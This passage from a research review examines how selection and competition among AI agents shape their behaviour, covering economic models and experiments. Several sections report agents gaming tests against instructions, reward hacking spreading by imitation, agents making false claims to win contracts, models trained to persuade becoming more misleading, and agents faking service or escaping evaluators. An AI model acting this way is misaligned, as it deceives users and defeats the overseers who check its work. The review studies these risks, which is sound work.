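Service to humans is harder to sustain than cooperation within a group, because competition between groups can favour cooperation but works against giving to outsiders. A fleet of sales agents gets richer by overcharging its customers and poorer by spending part of its income on people outside the fleet. Suppose the agents in one fleet give half their output to humans, the agents in another give nothing, and both fleets grow by reinvesting what they keep. The generous fleet then grows half as fast. Both terms of the Price equation are negative, because givers become a smaller share of a mixed fleet and fleets with more givers grow more slowly than fleets with fewer.

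Most AI systems avoid this problem today because people pay for them, so an AI that serves its customers earns the money to expand. Economists have begun to model what could happen if expansion depended less on serving customers.

### Buyers who cannot quite see what they buy

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) begins with an economy in which humans own everything. Firms buy machines, and each machine uses electricity to make goods for people and copies of itself. The machine's software, which every copy inherits, determines how it divides its output between the two, while the firm decides how much electricity to supply. In the efficient economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself and devotes the rest of its output to goods. The danger is a copying error that leads a machine to make slightly more than one copy.

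If buyers know exactly what each machine's software does, prices can keep the error from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for machines that make too many copies, so a firm that owns one would lose money by giving it enough electricity to spread. But if the faulty machines sell for the same price as the others, they spread even when buyers can tell them apart.

Now suppose buyers see only a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. The error follows a triangular distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, so errors near those limits are rare. A normal machine can therefore have a reading as high as 1.1. In the table, buyers destroy every copy from a machine with a reading above 1.1.

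| Copies made | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| **1.05** | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| **1.01** | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| **1.001** | 0.005% | 1.001 |

A machine that makes 5% too many copies dies out, but one that makes 1% too many spreads. More accurate readings would expose smaller deviations, but a small enough deviation would always still spread, because the risk of detection shrinks faster than the gain. Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the readings, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing, even though people still control the electricity.

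The proof depends on how likely the errors are to fall near their limits. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching a machine that made 1% too many copies, which would be enough to stop it. Buyers could also compare a machine's software with an approved version without understanding either, much as Bostrom proposed for digital minds. That would catch copying errors, but buyers couldn't use it to judge whether a new version, which is supposed to differ from the old one, serves people slightly less well.

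### Agents that police one another

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Chassang (2026) considers a world where people write the constitutions that AI agents start with, and the agents make all the decisions after that. The agents still need one another to produce anything, so they might pressure each other to give humans something by refusing to deal with agents that give them nothing.

The model is a farming game in which some agents grow barley and others grow hops. Each round, the game pairs them at random, and agents can see each other's constitutions before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, each gets beer and decides how much to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms close every round, and new farms go to existing farmers in proportion to what they invested. Each new farm inherits its owner's constitution.

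Altruists, who send half their beer to humans and trade with anyone, soon disappear because selfish farmers get as much beer from each trade as altruists do but invest twice as much of it.

Altruists could refuse to trade with farmers who don't share. This keeps selfish farmers out at first, but a farmer who shares and still trades with everyone does just as well as the enforcers. Such second-order free riders, who also threaten ordinary punishment, can become common by chance, and then selfish farmers can exploit them. Adding a rule against trading with farmers who trade with everyone leaves the same weakness, because nobody penalises a farmer who ignores the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can break down in this way, starting with the last one.

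A recursive rule solves that problem. Its followers refuse to trade with anyone whose constitution is weaker than their own, including anyone who lacks this very rule, so a farmer who weakens any part of the constitution loses every partner among them. Let $g$ be the share of beer that enforcers send to humans and $x$ the share of farmers who are selfish. Selfish farmers can trade only with each other, so they invest $x$ on average, while enforcers invest $(1-g)(1-x)$. Enforcers therefore gain ground as long as

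$$x < \frac{1-g}{2-g}$$

If they give away half their beer, they can repel any invasion that starts with less than a third of the population.

This makes the norm evolutionarily stable, but it isn't stochastically stable, so it doesn't survive in the long run if mutations never stop. Enforcers are at a disadvantage in two ways when they are rare, because they give beer away and turn down most trades. In a population of $N = 10$, a single selfish mutant among enforcers takes over about once in 38 attempts, while a single enforcer among selfish farmers takes over about once in 20,000. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the enforcers' long-run share is

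$$\frac{(1-g)^{N-1}}{1+(1-g)^{N-1}}$$

which is about 0.2%. If they gave away only a tenth of their beer, it would be 28%.

In larger populations the long-run share is even smaller, but the population may take far longer to reach it. Among 100 enforcers who give away half their beer, each selfish mutant has about four chances in a billion billion of taking over. A norm that would eventually collapse in theory could therefore last for an enormous time if mutations are rare and independent. But an update that rewrote a third of the constitutions at once could end it immediately.

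Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcement, in which agents adjust their principles to their share of the population. While pragmatists are a minority, they act exactly like selfish farmers, trading with everyone and giving humans nothing. Once they are a majority, they can start refusing to trade with selfish farmers. They start giving to humans later, and if they intend to give half their beer, they must wait until they make up at least two thirds of the population. At 80%, for example, a pragmatist who gives away half its beer still invests 0.4 on average, compared with 0.2 for a selfish farmer.

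Pragmatists therefore never grow more slowly than selfish farmers. With only these two types and rare, symmetric mutations, the population spends at least half its time in the state where everyone is a pragmatist and humans receive their full share. The pragmatists' approach is strategy stealing with a rule for when to stop. It has the same weakness, because people who need help while pragmatists are in a minority get nothing.

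### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang then had an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, play the game. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and each of four starting constitutions had 10 runs. In every run, all farms began with the same constitution:

- **Altruist:** return at least half the beer to humans.
- **Enforcer:** also reject partners who don't commit to returning at least 40%.
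- **Norm enforcer:** also reject partners who aren't selective about their own partners, including by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** return half if the trading partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. Apply all the trading rules only if farms returned more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. Below that, require only that partners return something.

In each round, 40 farms changed owners. For each farm, the model also had a 25% chance of rewriting one principle from scratch, using only the last round's events. Every farm then revised its whole constitution of at most ten principles. The constitution was also the farm's only memory, so rules about humans had to share the space with notes on which seeds grew well.

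| | Altruist | Enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of beer sent to humans** | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| **Beer sent to humans** | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| **Total beer produced** | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| **Trades that succeeded** | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatists turned down about as many trades but still gave humans about a quarter more beer than either group of enforcers.

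Giving declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three returned only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatists returned more than the others throughout. Few farms became completely selfish. Instead, commitments to humans became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Refusing trades outlasted giving, so many farms still followed this norm after most of its benefit to humans had gone.

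The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from selection. Rewriting could have weakened the principles even if expansion didn't depend on giving, and when the farms revised their constitutions, they saw how many new farms they had won. Giving new farms to owners at random would help separate the effects of selection and rewriting.

The ranking was mostly the same with other models. Ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with public weights, gave shares of 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, pragmatists again did best, but simple enforcers did better than norm enforcers under one of the two rewriting methods.

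The most important assumption is that agents can see each other's constitutions and that these constitutions govern what agents do. A company can publish a constitution, but outsiders may be unable to check that its AI follows the constitution in each decision unless the company reveals trade secrets. Chassang suggests that agents could judge partners by their past choices instead, but this is untested in the model.

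Production must also remain decentralised. No farmer in the game can make beer alone, so farmers are harmed when others refuse to trade with them. A company that could grow both crops would not need to trade with other farmers, and Chassang accepts that agents could not police it. A small number of language model suppliers might be less of a problem, as long as many separate agents used their models.

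The proofs also assume that mutations towards selfishness and towards enforcement are equally likely, which is probably optimistic because there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to rediscover it. In the model, new farms also inherit whole constitutions, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread ideas and techniques through a shared message board without copying themselves in full.

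### Human help as insurance

People have nothing to offer AI in the farming game, but in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) they can repair it. Copies of a model share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. People may then choose which systems to restore. If they favour those that have served them, serving humans works as insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal times but helps it recover from a failure.

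In the model, a share $a$ of a lineage's copies serve humans, and the rest work only on replicating themselves. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves $m$ successors and a serving copy leaves $m(1-c)$. With probability $p$, a failure hits the whole lineage instead. Each copy then leaves $h_A$ successors through the lineage's own repairs, plus $h_H$ more if humans restore it. They restore a serving copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately people target their help. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

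$$p\log\big[h_A+(1-s)h_H+a(2s-1)h_H\big]+(1-p)\log\big[m(1-ac)\big]$$

The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. If no copies serve humans, people target perfectly and the lineage cannot repair itself, the first failure ends it, however fast it had grown before. The share of serving copies that maximises growth is

$$a^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left(1-s+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right)$$

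or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The table shows this share when failures hit 2% of generations and serving humans costs a copy 10% of its growth.

| Targeting accuracy | AI cannot repair itself | AI's own repairs are a tenth of what humans can provide |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 20% | 10% |
| **95%** | 15% | 4% |
| **90%** | 8% | 0 |
| **85%** | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours some service to humans only if targeting accuracy is above $s_{\min}$ or, equivalently, if the ratio $h_A/h_H$ is below $h_{\max}$:

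$$s_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)c+2p},\qquad h_{\max}=\frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c}-(1-s)$$

With the numbers in the table, people need about 86% accuracy even if AI cannot repair itself at all. Once AI's own repairs reach about a fifth of what humans can provide, service disappears even if people are perfectly accurate.

These results assume that copies act independently, so some can serve humans while others replicate. If all copies of a model act alike, the lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full service or none. With the same numbers and no self-repair, full service then requires targeting accuracy of about 99.4%.

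Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If people also give the copies they favour extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of their normal growth, selection favours full service whenever $(2s-1)B \ge c$. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% is enough to offset the 10% of growth lost to service.

### How the insurance can fail

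AI lineages may stop needing human repairs. If the same resources protect a lineage better when used for self-repair than for serving humans, selection switches entirely to self-repair. Population growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can provide only a fixed amount of help after each failure, doubling the number of copies halves the help available to each one, so the lineage's own repairs matter twice as much relative to human help. If AI can keep growing without human help, service to humans eventually disappears.

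People may also stop targeting their help at the AI systems that serve humans. Targeting requires someone to find out which systems really served humans, but everyone can enjoy the better AI that results. It is therefore a public good, and people who leave the work to others do slightly better. Lo and Zhao treat careful people, who do this work, and careless people, who don't, as inherited types. In their model, the careful type dies out if the benefits are fully shared. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can persist, but only if there are enough of them to make serving humans worthwhile for AI.

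As in Ao and Wu's model, human inheritance is too slow to matter soon, but customers and companies have the same temptation to let someone else pay for testing. A government could fund evaluations and use the results to direct help, though Lo and Zhao leave such institutions out of the model.

Even when selection favours some service, it may not be enough for people. Suppose each serving copy adds $b$ to human population growth, each self-directed copy subtracts $d$, and AI's influence grows without limit as AI becomes more numerous. The human population can then keep growing only if

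$$a^* > \frac{d}{b+d}$$

If one self-directed copy does as much harm as one serving copy does good, more than half the copies must serve humans for the good to outweigh the harm, but the highest share in the table is 20%. If a serving copy does nine times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm, more than a tenth must serve. In that case, a targeting accuracy of 95% would be enough for an AI that cannot repair itself, but 90% would not. If too few copies serve humans and AI can outgrow humans without their help, the human population in the model falls to zero.

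Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from wide ranges, assuming that AI could not repair itself and that people gave no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough service in only 2.4% of them. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36%. These figures show how much the result depends on rewards in normal times, but they aren't probabilities of survival, because the ranges were illustrative guesses.

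AI's complete dependence on human repair protects people in a different way. If a harmful AI population causes human numbers to fall, fewer people are left to repair it, so the next failures shrink it and people can recover. Luck matters more when AI can repair itself and grow alone. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, AI's service reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these successful runs, five failures during the first human generation slowed AI's growth enough for people to become more numerous and more useful to it. An unsuccessful run had only one early failure.

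Punishing self-directed AI may work while humans still control deployment, but harsher punishment isn't always better. Suppose evaluators misjudge 10% of systems, and serving humans reduces growth by 10%, faking service by 15% and escaping control by 20%. Systems that serve humans then grow fastest only if those judged self-directed lose between about 12% and 56% of their successors. With a lighter penalty, openly selfish systems grow fastest. With a heavier one, fakers do, because they avoid the penalty while some honest systems are punished by mistake. Deception that evaluators cannot catch had a similar advantage in Harris's model.

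The effects of control may also fade quickly once it ends. If always serving humans reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation and people no longer reward it, the lineage's size relative to a selfish rival falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation.

### Learning which conduct people reward

People can also influence which copies survive by rewarding conduct as well as results. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule. In its main example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. All copies face the same conditions, and only those that make the rewarded choice leave successors.

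If every copy in a lineage always completes the task, each succeeds 80% of the time, but the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. Where people never reward breaking the rule, no copy in the fastest-growing lineage breaks it.

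This result depends on all copies facing the same risk. If each copy faced independent conditions, a lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. An automated test that rewards only completed tasks also favours agents that ignore the rule, so passing it is weak evidence of how an agent will behave among people.

Giving the agent fixed weights for the task and the rule doesn't fully solve the problem. If the task has any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. For example, an assistant that should never share a document will almost certainly share it if the request is urgent enough. Brennan and colleagues compare this with an agent that counts which choice people have rewarded in each situation. With enough experience, this agent comes to make each choice as often as people reward it, whatever the task is worth.

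Later training can reverse what the agent learned. Suppose people rewarded only the rule the first 1,000 times the agent met a situation, and the agent then enters an environment that rewards only the task. The agent will break the rule at least half the time after another 1,000 exposures. But a single copy is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once after 37 exposures, and if 100 copies run at once, at least one is more likely than not to have broken it after only four exposures each. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result will break the rule at least half the time after at most seven exposures, however much experience it had before.

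Developers can avoid this by building in an absolute prohibition, but then the agent can't learn that the prohibition was a mistake. Learning from people's rewards doesn't guarantee good conduct either, because people may reward the wrong things, as GPT-4o's users did with flattery.

### Why the models reach different answers

| | What sustains service or good conduct | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
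| **Ely and Szentes** | Prices that reflect exactly what each machine does | Deviations too small for buyers to detect |
| **Chassang** | Other agents' refusal to trade with those that don't share | Continual mutation; having too few enforcers |
| **Lo and Zhao** | Human repairs and rewards for AI that serves people | Poor targeting; AI that can repair itself |
| **Brennan and colleagues** | Human rewards for following rules | Later training that rewards only tasks |

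In all four models, behaviour that benefits humans lasts only if something makes up for the growth it sacrifices. The offsetting advantage may come from buyers, other agents or the people AI serves, but they must be able to tell which systems deserve it. This fits the earlier results on visible preferences.

The models differ on how accurately people must judge whether a machine serves them. In Ely and Szentes's model, even almost perfect information isn't enough, while Lo and Zhao find that people can make some mistakes. The difference comes largely from the variants each model allows. In Lo and Zhao's model, a copy either serves humans or doesn't, so people have a clear difference to look for. Ely and Szentes allow a machine to serve people very slightly less than its rivals do.

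Real AI systems can probably reduce their service gradually. In Chassang's simulation, enforcers promised to give humans half their beer but accepted partners who promised only 40%. A farm could therefore cut its gift by a fifth without losing partners, and the constitutions tended to weaken gradually. This suggests that Lo and Zhao's accuracy thresholds may be too low for systems that can reduce their service in small steps.

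Ely and Szentes may also be too pessimistic because their model leaves out developers who notice a gradual change and reverse it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers who keep correcting their systems could offset steady selection pressure, as long as they can measure the change and their competitors don't make the corrections too expensive.

The models also differ in what AI needs from humans. The farming agents need nothing, so generosity survives only if the agents enforce it among themselves. Lo and Zhao's systems may need repairs, but today's AI companies need people's money even when nothing has failed. Sales revenue is a normal-time reward, and in Lo and Zhao's model a large enough normal-time reward can sustain full service. Revenue would offer less protection if buyers couldn't judge what they were getting, or if AI companies earned most of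 their income from other AI systems.

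## What has spread in experiments with competing AI agents

Chassang's simulation didn't show how much of the decline in giving came from selection and how much from rewriting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in a simpler experiment.

### One model in two markets

Each market had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds they answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of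 the five most profitable survivors.

Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not have planned to exploit the rules.

An agent broke even in the first market if 80% of its answers were right, and it broke even in the second if it wrote 100 tokens per problem. At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per problem, so the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

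| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the condition without selection, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and altered copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Accuracy rose to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. In terms of the Price equation, this condition measures redesign alone.

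We should therefore judge the effect of selection in the first market by comparing 94% with 67%, not with 37%. That difference is significant, but the one in token use is not. In the market where tokens cost money, selection overcame any tendency towards more careful prompts and left accuracy 57 points below the control. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. The surviving prompts there contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while those from the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

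### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in a market that did not reward it. It fell because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which have a common cause and so change together under selection. Writing out the steps of a long multiplication makes a language model more likely to get it right, but also uses more tokens.

The Price equation shows how this works. Let $z_1$ be an agent's token use and $z_2$ its accuracy. Suppose that fitness depends only on token use, and that each extra token changes relative fitness by $\gamma$. Selection then changes average accuracy by

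$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{f_{\text{mean}}},\, z_2\right) = \gamma\,\operatorname{Cov}(z_1, z_2)$$

If tokens are expensive, $\gamma$ is negative, so average accuracy falls whenever accuracy is positively correlated with token use. Suppose half the agents show their working, write 400 tokens and are right 80% of the time, while the other half answer at once, write 100 tokens and are right 10% of the time. If the second half multiply twice as fast, they make up two thirds of the population after one generation, and average accuracy falls from 45% to 33%.

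Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this link. A company that selects agents for speed or low cost may not know what else it is selecting for. Buyers could prevent a collapse like this one if they could check the answers.

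### Copying the successful

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had earlier found that selection could make language models more generous. They used a game in which one agent can give some of its resources to another, who receives twice the amount. Agents never meet the same partner again, but a donor can see what the recipient gave in the previous round and how generous the recipient's partner in that round had been. After 12 rounds, the richest six of the 12 agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

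Over ten such generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average, which in this game means they gave more. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents gave less. Three of the five Claude populations became much more cooperative. Their first generations had given away 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests that cooperation grows only when initial giving is above a threshold, as in a coordination game, but five runs are too few to establish this. When agents could also spend some of their own resources to destroy a recipient's, Claude populations became even richer, but Gemini populations became poorer because they punished each other in 14% of encounters.

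New agents based on Claude were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so cooperation may have risen partly because of how Claude rewrites strategies. Vallinder and Hughes had no condition without selection to measure this effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues added one for that reason. Each population in the 2024 experiment also ran on a single model, so the results don't show whether generous Claude agents would survive among GPT-4o agents.

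*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) put different models into the same population. It simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The model wrote a strategy in plain language and then turned it into computer code, which played for the user. After each generation of games, every user looked at one other user and could copy that user's model and instruction, but not the strategy itself. Copying was more likely if the other user had earned more.

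The users played three 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, members' contributions are doubled and split equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, members harvest a resource that recovers only if enough of them hold back. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows to 100% at the highest.

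| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Random groups of four are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, and Willis and colleagues think the success of such groups kept cooperation going. But a contributor still loses half of each unit even in a group of four, so it probably also mattered that many strategies contributed only if others did.

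These agents could not talk, recognise one another, punish anyone or choose their partners. The experiment therefore shows what imitation does without most of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation among people.

### Scarcity and the choice of mates

Competition can also change how agents behave without replacing any of their strategies. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small grid world, where they could gather food, trade, fight or move. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn and died when it had none left. (The title refers to a psychological law that performance peaks at a moderate level of stress.)

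| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (two runs)** | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| **4** | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| **5** | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| **6** | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| **7** | 8 | 19 | 20 |

The agents traded most under moderate pressure (5 units of food). They traded less under extreme pressure (7 units), mostly because they died sooner. They still made 0.4 trades a turn at 7 units, compared with 0.48 at 5 units and about 0.2 at 2 units.

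In another run, food was easy to get but agents had to persuade a partner to reproduce with them. They made 17 attempts, had three offspring and never attacked one another. Having to persuade a partner could well make agents more peaceful, but this run also used a smaller grid and lasted only 40 turns. Pasichnyk ran it only once, like all but one of the settings in the table. No strategies passed from one game to the next, so the results are about how one model responds to its surroundings, not which values selection favours.

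### Winning an audience by training

Training changes a single model's weights, whereas bankruptcy in the market for prompts changed which agents were in the population. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version and to predict the audience's reasons.

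The next table compares the trained models with the originals on subjects that did not appear in training. Another language model judged which messages were false or misleading.

| | Contests won against the original | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
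| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, although they were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou describe the largest change as a 189% rise in disinformation, which amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. The gains in persuasion also carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

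It is less clear that the false claims themselves persuaded anyone. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change by revising its own instructions after a defeat, which needs neither training nor a population. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent was given its true abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' claims. A second copy of GPT-4o was given the facts and counted the false claims. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

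When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models tested won 2% to 10% of contracts before the revision and 20% to 48% after it. GPT-5 improved from 6% to 48%. The share of its turns that contained a deception rose from 64% to 78%, and the share rose for every other model too. But the models were already deceptive before the revision, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

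Ying and colleagues also told some agents to look for honest strategies and others to look for deceptive ones. Both kinds could win, but deceptive strategies worked better in new scenarios. Qwen3-Max's deceptive strategy won every contract in nine unfamiliar scenarios, while its honest one won 67%. The strategies meant to be honest still involved false claims. After revising its strategy with guidance toward honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract but made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after revising without guidance.

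Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their claim that deception is evolutionarily stable, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no honest newcomers challenged a deceptive population. The client also had no way to check the agents' claims or remember who had lied.

### How cheating spreads by example

Agents may copy a practice simply because they see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

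When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without such an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read that the system would accept any code that passed the tests.

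Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. A rejected cheat no longer looks permitted, but agents can still learn from it how to pass a test that every honest program fails. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they arrived before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

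Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. Nothing in the networks was labelled. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but where they posted warnings, it was only 12% by the end. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The planted cheater cannot have started all the cheating, because at most six of the 191 agents that were free to choose, or about 3%, could see it in the first round. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, seeing this raised cheating from zero to 14%.

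Agents in these experiments copied cheating from each other, which made it fit in the sense that matters for selection, even though cheats did not earn more money or leave more successors. Misbehaviour seems to have spread in a similar way through the message board that agents shared during the Hugging Face break-in, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the strength of this effect is not yet clear.

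### Behaviour that lasts and behaviour that doesn't

A single act of cheating is weak evidence of an agent's values. The evidence is stronger if the agent behaves the same way in new situations and its successors do too. Vaid's agents partly met the first condition. On a second problem within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the cheating that spread in those networks was closer to a local custom than to a lasting change in values.

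Training has a more lasting effect than written rules, since El and Zou's models behaved differently even on products and candidates they had never seen. Pilgrim's agents passed their written rules to successors, but the experiment tested those rules only on arithmetic. An agent prompted to stay silent might do poor work on every task or only on those that require long calculations.

Values in the everyday sense can also spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) prompted one of six agents on a coding project to convert the others to a cause, such as protecting whales or putting AI in charge of humans. A language model repeatedly revised the prompt based on how many agents each version had converted. An agent counted as converted if it advocated the cause in its own memory file. Some converts also stopped coding to work for the cause.

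Harmful causes spread less readily than benign ones, and agents were almost immune if their instructions included a short warning. Whichever cause they promoted, the most infectious prompts tended to use the same language about consciousness, persistence and "resonance". This mystical style is another correlated trait, which appeared when Papadopoulos and colleagues selected for conversions.

### How much depends on the model

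The choice of model had a very large effect in several of these experiments. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agents took up the cause of putting AI in charge, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did not. However, no developer's models are reliably the most resistant. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

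The same instruction can also produce different behavior in different models. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy against all the sequences of moves that three opponents could make in seven rounds. In the common pool game, Gemini's "collective" strategies held back 33% of the time, hardly more than the 28% for Claude's "selfish" ones. Someone who recorded only which instruction spread could therefore misjudge how the agents would behave.

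But the outcome also depends on the market. Pilgrim and colleagues used the same model throughout and got opposite results in their two markets. A model determines which behaviours are easy to produce and which traits go together, and the market then selects among them.

When users can switch models, competition may also favor a particular model rather than a particular instruction. In Willis and colleagues' common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, with 43% telling it to be collective and 41% telling it to be selfish. Gemini's strategies did well in small groups under either instruction, so competition mainly spread tendencies that the users had not asked for.

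## Whether survival is evidence of goodness

The simulated market that charged Claude agents for every token ended up full of agents that wrote little and got nine in ten answers wrong. Their survival doesn't show that an adviser should put brevity ahead of accuracy. Yet people often treat survival as evidence that something is good, for instance when they call a custom time-tested, and some serious thinkers defend this inference.

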